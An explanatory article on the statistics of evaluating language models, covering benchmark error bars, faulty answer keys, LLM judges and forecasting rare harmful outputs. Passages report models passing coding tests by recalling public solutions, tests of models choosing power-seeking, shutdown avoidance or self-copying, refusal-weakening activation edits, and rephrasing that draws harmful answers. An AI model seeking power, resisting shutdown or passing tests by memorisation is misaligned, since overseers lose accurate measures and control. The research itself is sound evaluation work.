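A robotaxi samples real traffic by driving in it, but a language model is usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that somebody wrote, with a rule for grading the answers. The result is usually the percentage of correct answers, which developers use in safety decisions as well as in advertising. This percentage depends on the model's ability, on which questions the benchmark contains, and on how often the grader makes a mistake.

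### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is how well a language model does on the benchmark's questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

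The two need different error bars. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let x be the chance that it answers a particular question correctly. If an evaluator asks n questions K times each, the variance of the average score around the benchmark accuracy is

(average of x(1 − x)) / (nK),

because only luck in the answers can move the score. Around the generalized accuracy, the variance is

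(variance of x + (average of x(1 − x)) / K) / n,

because another set of n questions might have been easier or harder.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. For 198 questions, the size of a popular set of graduate-level science questions named GPQA-Diamond, the margins are:

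| Answers per question | 95% margin for benchmark accuracy | 95% margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 points | ±7.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.8 points | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±4.1 points |

Repeating the questions can make the first margin arbitrarily small, but the second never falls below 4.0 points without new questions. An evaluator who treated all 19,800 answers in the last row as independent would report a margin of 0.7 points, almost six times too narrow for a claim about other questions.

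Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found that the models it ranked were clearly distinguishable when every answer counted as a separate observation. When the comparison used one score per subject, the intervals overlapped so much that three models could each have ranked fourth.

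Benchmark accuracy is enough to show which model did better on a particular test. A safety claim is nearly always about requests the model has not yet received, so it requires at least generalized accuracy.

### The mixed model

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical tool that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it gives each language model i an ability μ and each question j an easiness u:

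log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ_i + u_j.

p is the chance that language model i answers question j correctly. The left side is the log-odds, which can be any number while p stays between 0 and 1. The abilities are unknown constants, and the easiness values are random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Statisticians call the model "mixed" because it combines constants with random draws. Software finds the abilities and the σ that best fit the recorded answers. A language model's generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole bell curve.

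That average can differ substantially from performance on a typical question. If a language model has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of average easiness and σ is 2, its generalized accuracy is only about 80%, because hard questions lower its accuracy more than easy ones raise it.

On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals. It also showed which questions were hard for the 22 language models. Chemistry questions were harder than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

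The mixed model can also split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their accuracy varied more between questions, but their answers to any one question were more consistent. In the extreme case, one system would always fail the same 17% of questions and another would fail every question 17% of the time. Their accuracy would be the same, but asking again would help only with the second system, and only the first would have specific weak points that somebody could fix. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents and recommends running each task several times to find out which kind of failure an agent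 has.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and NIST claims them only for statistical models that are "well specified". A bell curve describes question difficulty poorly if a language model handles most questions easily but fails nearly all of one unusual kind. Evaluators can check the curve against the data, but the check is weakest for rare, very hard questions, which matter most for safety.

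The simple mixed model also assumes that each language model has a single ability. Suppose model A answers 90% of chemistry questions and 50% of physics questions correctly, and model B does the reverse. The mixed model gives them the same ability and predicts 70% for both in both subjects, which wouldn't help a laboratory that wanted to know about chemistry. Real benchmarks also mix abilities. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and it counts refusing or failing to provide that knowledge as the desired response. Researchers at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, found that WMDP scores were more strongly associated with general reasoning than with safety, and that better reasoners scored lower. A weak model can therefore look safe on WMDP because it doesn't know the answers.

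The choice of random effects also determines how widely the results apply. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compared language models on questions about research papers, with a random effect for each paper and a constant for each question, so its intervals apply to other papers but only to the same questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes two safety benchmarks, used a random effect for each prompt, so its results apply to similar prompts if the prompts tested are a fair sample of them.

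### A population that nobody sampled

Fitting a mixed model cannot show whether the questions are a fair sample. Miller's formulas assume that the questions are a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. The developers of almost every benchmark instead wrote or collected questions until they had enough, then removed some.

How a benchmark's questions were selected determines what an interval for generalized accuracy covers. GPQA-Diamond contains only questions that experts in the subject got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than people. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, selected by software engineers from 1,699 candidates. In each case, "similar questions" can only mean questions that the same people would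 have collected and kept if they had repeated the process. The interval applies to those questions, not to the different ones that a hospital or bank would give the model.

Suppose a safety benchmark has 1,000 prompts on each of ten topics, and a language model gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts on nine topics and 20% on the tenth. Its failure rate on the benchmark is 2.9%, with a 95% margin of about 0.3 points. If half of the requests in actual use concern the tenth topic, the failure rate in use is 10.5%. A larger benchmark with the same mix would only narrow the margin around 2.9%. A developer can reweight the topics if it knows how common each one is in use, or start from a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did when it simulated a deployment.

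An evaluator also has to decide which levels of a benchmark to treat as samples. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, groups its questions into subjects and its subjects into four domains, such as the humanities. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) treats the four domains as fixed because four are too few to show how domains vary in general. Its results therefore apply only to those four domains, not to academic knowledge as a whole.

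### Related questions

In a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduced in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), Ted Sanders of OpenAI shows that a benchmark's sample size can be ambiguous. If a science benchmark has 3 topics and 150 questions, and a single trained model answers each question 10 times, the sample size could be 1,500 answers, 150 questions, 3 topics or 1 model.

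The answer depends on how strongly the scores within a group resemble each other. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and any two scores in a group have correlation ρ. Each group's total then has a variance of

mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where σ² is now the variance of a single score. With independent questions it would be mσ². The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, and dividing the number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. For 1,000 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is

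1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7,

and 1,000 / 3.7 is about 270. The margin of error is √3.7, or 1.9 times, as wide as the usual formula suggests. Longer groups barely help. With 100 groups and the same correlation, the equivalent number can never exceed 100 / 0.3, or about 333, however many questions each group contains. A team with money for more questions should spend it on new groups.

When ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the groups make no difference. When ρ is 1, each group counts as a single question. Miller's "clustered" standard error estimates the within-group correlation from the scores themselves, so nobody has to guess ρ. He applied it to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

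| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages of text | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages of text | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. DROP has the most questions but provides only a little over a third as much information as RACE-H. It has nearly four times as many questions as MGSM but provides only about 45% more information. MGSM is close to the textbook case above, since its groups of ten imply a correlation of about 0.28.

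The correction assumes that the groups are independent. Benchmark questions are correlated when they share a passage, problem or topic. Their order usually makes no difference, whereas on a protection system one failure might make the next more likely. An evaluator who overlooks a grouping, such as several passages from the same book, will still report too narrow an interval.

### From Miller's paper to current practice

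Researchers had raised some of these points before. Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many test sets were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed. But Miller's paper gave evaluators of language models formulas for routine use, and most later work responds to it. He criticised the Llama 3 report, one of the few to include error bars, because its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow.

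His other main recommendation is to compare two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so this cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions. In his example, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability takes about 970 independent questions. It would take about 3,600 if the differences were correlated within groups of ten as strongly as in the calculation above. With 198 questions, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

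The standard formula relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a large sample, but the most demanding benchmarks are often small because experts have to write them. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*), nominal 95% intervals from 100 independent questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on smaller sets, and Miller's clustered version of the formula also failed when data were scarce.

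The standard formula works worst for perfect scores. If a language model gets all 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two other methods, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which both put the lower end at 84%. A safety test that finds no failures is also a perfect score, so the standard formula is useless there, and the rule of three is a simple replacement.

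Other researchers use hierarchical models, which treat answers as grouped within questions, questions within tasks, and tasks within broader abilities. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses one to decide when an evaluation has collected enough data, building on the earlier HiBayES software. These models estimate performance on each task partly from results on the others, which gives steadier estimates for tasks with few questions. This is a drawback for safety, because when a language model fails unusually often on one of those small tasks, its estimated failure rate there is lower than the task's own results suggest.

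In January 2026 NIST also published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, voluntary draft guidance on running benchmarks that was open for comment until the end of March. *evalci* (2026) offers free software for Miller's methods. It notes that every routine in the software is decades old and that researchers still largely report benchmark scores without error bars.

### Wrong grades

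All of these error bars assume the grades are right. Wrong grades fit Huber's contamination model, in which an unknown fraction ε of the data can come from any distribution. If up to a fraction ε of the grades may be wrong, in either direction, an observed failure rate r is compatible with any true rate from r − ε to r + ε. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but does not narrow this range.

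Suppose a language model answers every prompt in a safety test without a recorded failure, and up to 1% of the grades may be wrong:

| Answers with no recorded failure | 95% upper bound if the grades are right | 95% upper bound if 1% may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

No number of answers would support a claim of less than 1%. Such a claim would require better grading or evidence that grading errors are rarer than 1%.

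In 2026, audits of three well-known benchmarks found that far more than 1% of their problems were faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, a language model must fix a reported bug in a program, and automatic tests determine whether the repair is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. In another, the tests checked repairs to three bugs, but the description covered only one.

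The 59.4% applies only to those 138 problems, which the team chose because o3 struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is nearly five times the sampling margin of 3.4 points on the best score at the time, 80.9%. The share of faulty problems could be higher, since this audit did not cover the other 362. But the share of wrong grades could be lower, because an incorrect repair should fail even when the problem is faulty.

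Errors also inflated scores, because some passes reflected memory more than skill. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some of them from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning showed that it knew about a later version of the software, which contained the unstated requirement.

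OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. Investigators working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The best language models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have come from tests that checked too little. The human reviewers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted reviewers in 4.1%. The size of ε is therefore uncertain by several percentage points.

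Mathematics benchmarks have a similar problem, although a mathematical answer ought to be easier to check than a program. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that take specialists hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), all scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

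A wrong answer key takes the same points from every good model, so a ranking can survive a large ε, but a claim that a model's ability is below some threshold can't. If a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it is too weak to carry out a cyberattack, a test that rejects correct solutions makes the model look safer than it is. On a test for harmful answers, the dangerous mistake is passing an answer that should have failed. Audits that start from failed tasks, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, find correct answers that were rejected but are likely to miss wrongly passed ones, a bias that could also have arisen at Sizewell B.

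Grading errors can also distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers tested whether agents could predict which customer-service tasks they would get right. When the answer key was wrong, a correctly confident agent looked overconfident. Almost every agent scored better at these predictions on a subset of tasks without the known grading errors.

### Correcting for a known error rate

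Benchmarks with free-form answers often use another language model as the judge. If the judge's error rates are known, arithmetic can remove their average effect. Let a be the share of acceptable answers that the judge wrongly flags as failures, and b the share of real failures that it misses. Flagged answers are either real failures that the judge caught or false alarms, so

observed rate = (1 − b) × true rate + a × (1 − true rate).

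Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured failure rate for the judge's errors, using a method that Rogan and Gladen published for disease rates. If a judge flags 12% of answers, and it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers and misses 10% of failures, the corrected failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10), or 8.2%.

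People usually estimate a and b by grading some of the answers themselves. If they grade 200 acceptable answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10, they estimate a at 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This adds a margin of about 3.3 points to the corrected rate, which doesn't shrink even if the judge grades a million more answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the statistical theory, which assumes that the calibration answers and the test answers are independent samples.

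The division also magnifies errors when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to several models. Suppose two language models each fail 10% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of failures from both. It wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers from the first model but 8% from the second, perhaps because the second writes in an unusual style. If the judge's error rates on the first model are used to correct both results, the estimate is the correct 10% for the first model but 13.2% for the second. If the judge missed 65% of failures from both models, the estimate for the second would be 19%.

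The correction breaks down for rare failures. Suppose a language model fails once in 10,000 answers, and the judge has a = 1 in 1,000 and b = 10%. Out of a million answers, the judge catches 90 of the 100 real failures and wrongly flags about 1,000 acceptable answers. Eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. If the evaluator knows a only to within 0.0002, the number of false alarms could be anywhere from 800 to 1,200:

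| Assumed value of a | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| 0.0010 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 0.0012 | −1.2 in 10,000 |

A negative failure rate is impossible, so the evaluator learns only that the true rate is between zero and about three times the permitted failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the observed rate, setting it to a + (1 − a − b) × the permitted failure rate, but this has the same problem. For a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge may flag at most 10.9 answers in 10,000, but it would flag 10 even if the language model never failed. The difference of 0.9 is smaller than the uncertainty in the judge's false-alarm rate, which is 2 in 10,000.

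Estimating the judge's error rate on acceptable answers to within 0.0002 at 95% confidence takes about 96,000 human-graded acceptable answers. If those came from a random sample of the model's answers, the evaluator could count the failures in that sample instead of using a judge. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about ten, which gives an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.9 in 10,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human grades with a large set of judge grades and adds externally set limits on how bad the judge can be. At this failure rate, those limits would help only if they were far tighter than 0.0002.

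A better use of people's time is to recheck every answer the judge flags. They would read 1,090 answers instead of a million, and if they graded correctly, they would remove the false alarms and leave about 90 real failures. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator then needs only b, the share of failures the judge misses. The estimate is 1 in 10,000 if b is 10% and 1.8 in 10,000 if b is 50%. Measuring b requires a collection of known failures, and those that testers write on purpose may be easier to spot than those that occur in use. The judge's misses are among the answers it did not flag, and if b is 10%, people would have to read about 100,000 of those to find one.

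## Forecasting rare language-model behaviours from small tests

A small test usually contains none of the rarest failures. After 1,000 answers without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Widely used language models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million answers would occur hundreds of times a day. Researchers have tried to estimate such rare failure rates from small tests, either by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure and extrapolating, or by deliberately making failures more common and then correcting for the increase.

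### How close a query comes to failing

A query that gets a refusal 999 times may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), work done mostly at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred, not how likely it was. A test in which every answer was harmless can include one query with a p of 1 in 10,000 and another with a p of 1 in a billion.

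If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries that each have a p of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 63%, though no single query looks dangerous. More often a few queries have a far higher p than the rest and carry most of the risk, and a small test is likely to miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries. They convert each p to a score,

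score = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A p of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, a p of 1% has −1.53, and a p of 50% has 0.37. The score can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1, so extending a trend in the scores never produces a probability above 1.

### Why the highest scores should lie on a line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem concerns the highest of n independent draws. If the distribution of that highest value, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, the shape is one of only three. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the highest value is below x is

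exp(−e^(−(x − A)/B)),

where A and B are constants. For large x, the chance of exceeding x is then very close to e^(−(x − A)/B), and the scores of individual queries have the same kind of tail. Setting that chance to 1/n gives the score that the top 1/n of queries reach:

score(n) = A + B × log n.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the top score by the same amount.

The theorem does not guarantee the Gumbel shape. If the scores had a heavy tail, the highest ones would rise above the line, and if they had a ceiling, the highest ones would flatten out below it. Jones and colleagues support their choice by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the computing power rises. Taking the best of n queries is also a crude kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. The analogy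 is a reason to try the method, but only a test can show whether it works.

### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, the highest score represents the top 0.1% and the tenth highest the top 1%.
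3. Fit a straight line to the ten scores and the logarithms of those shares by least squares.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose p is at least 1 in a million for the top 1% of queries and at least 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%.

| Share of queries | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 1% | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million (measured) |
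| top 0.1% | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| top 0.01% | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| top 0.001% | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

The score rises by 0.41 at each step, which shrinks −log p by a third. The worst of 100,000 queries should have a p of about 1.7%. If the same line holds, collecting one answer to each of 100,000 queries has about a one in eight chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If a test collected one answer to each of only 1,000 queries, about one such test in 750 would find a harmful answer.

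The forecast depends heavily on a few points. If the top 0.1% had reached 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. If they had reached 1 in 3,000, it would rise to 6.8%. The position of the highest score is also partly luck. Nine times in ten, the highest-scoring of 1,000 queries belongs between the top 1 in 330 and the top 1 in 20,000, but the method always treats it as the top 1 in 1,000.

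A straight-line forecast can be wrong even if the theorem is correct. Normally distributed scores also have Gumbel-type maxima, but their tail gradually bends away from any straight line. A normal curve through the same two measured points gives 0.7% for the top 0.001%, less than half the straight-line forecast.

### How the forecasts turned out

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers removed any that already contained the key fact. They defined p as the probability that a model would reply to a query with one particular sentence containing that fact, and calculated it directly from the model's word probabilities. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude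 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

They compared the line with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from its tail. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten too high or too low.

| Test queries | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
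| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| All sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |

On a base-10 log scale, an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. More data improved the line's forecasts but barely improved those of the bell curve, whose fit depends mostly on ordinary queries. The line had no advantage when forecasting for 10,000 queries from only 100 test queries.

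The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Given its average error, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 2,500. A developer with a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to, and the method gives no error bars. Jones and colleagues list adding them as future work.

The line underestimated the highest p in 34% of forecasts and the log-normal in 72%, whereas an unbiased method would do so in half. A developer who relied on the log-normal would therefore usually think the model safer than it was. The gap between the two methods was wider in forecasts of how often a query would push the probability of the key word above a set threshold. The line was off by 0.8 orders of magnitude on average and the log-normal by 3.7.

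The probability of a fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can reveal the same fact in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Their predictions of whether the highest p would exceed 50% were correct three times out of four. This measure is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it required at least a million answers.

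They also tried the method on unhelpful motives instead of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to act as an assistant for sales, medicine or some other field, answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The line predicted the highest probability of choosing such an option with an average error of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the log-normal. The line was only slightly better in the cases where a developer would need a forecast, those in which no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. Its error there was 14 points, against 18 for the log-normal.

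### What the line takes for granted

In these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same generator, so only the number of queries changed. A developer would also have to show that its test queries resemble what its users send.

The sample must also have reached the tail. Suppose that one query in 50,000 uses a disguise that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores give no sign that one exists. The line in the earlier example would still give 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries, when the true figure is probably 90%. Robotaxi crash costs present the same problem because they are heavy-tailed, and most samples miss the largest losses.

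The longest forecasts in the study covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could be extended to billions of queries, but generating enough queries to check this would have cost too much. A billion queries is a million times as many as a test of 1,000.

Finally, the theory treats queries as independent draws, whereas people who misuse a model keep rewording a request that nearly worked. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on real queries after release, which would let a developer notice the highest scores rising, though it would detect gradual drift better than a sudden new trick.

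### Sampling a query's rare answers

The line needs a value of p for every test query, and for the worst of them p may be 1 in 10,000 or less. Measuring a p that small by repeated sampling takes many thousands of answers per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely words, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, more than 3 million in total, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

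Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a different model that misbehaves more often. Angell and colleagues make one by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(x) equal 1 if a judge finds x harmful and 0 otherwise. For k answers from the altered model, the estimate is

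(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives them half the time, making each one 5,000 times as likely. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and each is given a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4% of that value. With 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95% chance that none would be harmful.

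In practice, no alteration to the model raises the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into the estimates.

Weighting answers by P(x)/Q(x) makes the estimate right on average, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If half of the original model's harmful probability in the example belonged to answers that the altered model gives, in total, only once in a million times, each would have a weight of 50. In 1,999 studies out of 2,000, none of them would appear, and the estimate would be about half the true value. In the remaining study, one would appear, and the estimate would be about 1,000 times too high.

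A formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, shows where the trouble comes from. If μ is the true probability, r the share of harmful answers from the altered model, and k the number of answers, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/k) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

The first term shrinks as harmful answers become more common in the altered model. In the second, χ² measures how much the altered model's mix of harmful answers differs from the original's. If every harmful answer becomes more likely by the same factor, χ² is zero. In the changed example it is about 125,000, which makes the variance 25 times as large as with plain sampling. Even so, almost every individual study would look precise.

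Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights and penalise changes that concentrate on a few kinds of failure. They tested the method on more than 300 rare events whose probabilities, as low as 1 in a billion, they could check independently. On GPT-2, an early and small language model, 128 answers per estimate were enough for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. At the 95th percentile, the estimates were off by a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). For one family of events, in which particular words appear in the output, they report an average gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling, after accounting for the work of adjusting the weights.

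Those events were chosen partly because they were verifiable, and the largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights observed in a sample are not enough to establish that it covered failures nobody has seen. The altered model may never produce the kind of harmful answer that matters most.

### Working towards the tail in steps

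Sequential sampling replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones. The analyst gives every answer a severity score, keeps the prompts that produced the worst tenth, generates more prompts like them, and repeats until many answers are past the target. If each completed step keeps a share s of the sample, the process takes j steps, and f of the last N prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is

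s^j × f/N.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this to estimate how often models repeat themselves endlessly. For the model Qwen3-14B, they started with 1,000 random prompts and a target score of 0.99. The worst tenth of answers scored at least 0.38, the worst tenth of the next sample at least 0.57, and the worst tenth of the one after that at least 0.65. Of the final 1,000 prompts, 41% reached the target, which gives

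0.1³ × 0.41 = 4.1 in 10,000.

The whole procedure took 3,700 answers, because each step reuses 100 prompts and generates 900. Plain sampling would have found one or two cases in the same number of answers.

The method needed between 200 and 3,700 answers across 40 combinations of freely available models, prompt sources and behaviours. It requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so Eshra and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, answers about 1 in 3,000 of their prompts with 20,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. In four cases they repeated the estimate five times and compared it with plain sampling, and the averages fell within the 95% intervals. They claim accuracy only for probabilities within the range they checked.

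*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea while answers are still being written. The original model writes many answers to one prompt in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the procedure groups the unfinished answers by how likely they look to turn harmful, copies those that look most likely to, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the sum of the final weights of the harmful answers. For example, if 2 of 100 equally weighted answers look likely to turn harmful, together they carry 2% of the weight. If the procedure replaces them with 50 copies, each copy carries 0.04%. If 10 of those copies and no other answers turn out harmful, the estimate is 0.4%.

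Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the analyst groups the answers, although a bad grouping wastes effort. Because every answer comes from the original model, the analyst can also change the definition of harm afterwards and recount, whereas a model altered to produce one kind of harm may hardly ever produce another. A single estimate may still not be useful, because a small sample may contain no harmful answers.

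### The same model with different prompts

All of these methods estimate the probability of a behaviour for some set of prompts, and changing the prompts can change the estimate by more than any sampling error. Eshra and colleagues generate each prompt by picking 40 tokens at random from another model's vocabulary. When they used a different vocabulary, the estimated probabilities for the same model and behaviour changed by up to a factor of 100.

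| Model | Behaviour | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary | Prompts from a second vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Answer of 20,000 tokens or more | 0.9% | 55% (its own) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Answer of 20,000 tokens or more | 1.8% | 31% (its own) |
| Mistral 7B | Answer of 20,000 tokens or more | 9.0% | 1.9% (its own) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Endless repetition | 5.0% | 0.09% (Qwen2.5-0.5B's) |

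Mistral looks the worst of the first three models with the first set of prompts and the best with each model's own vocabulary. Both columns give correct probabilities, each for a particular set of strange prompts. Eshra and colleagues write that readers should treat their results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A common set of prompts is useful for comparing models or checking whether a repair worked, but a claim about failures in use still needs an operational profile, which here is the distribution of users' prompts.

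The effect also occurs with ordinary prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer. A test that includes one wording of each request therefore gives little idea of what happens when thousands of people ask in their own words. A persistent user can also get a harmful answer by rephrasing, without any skill.

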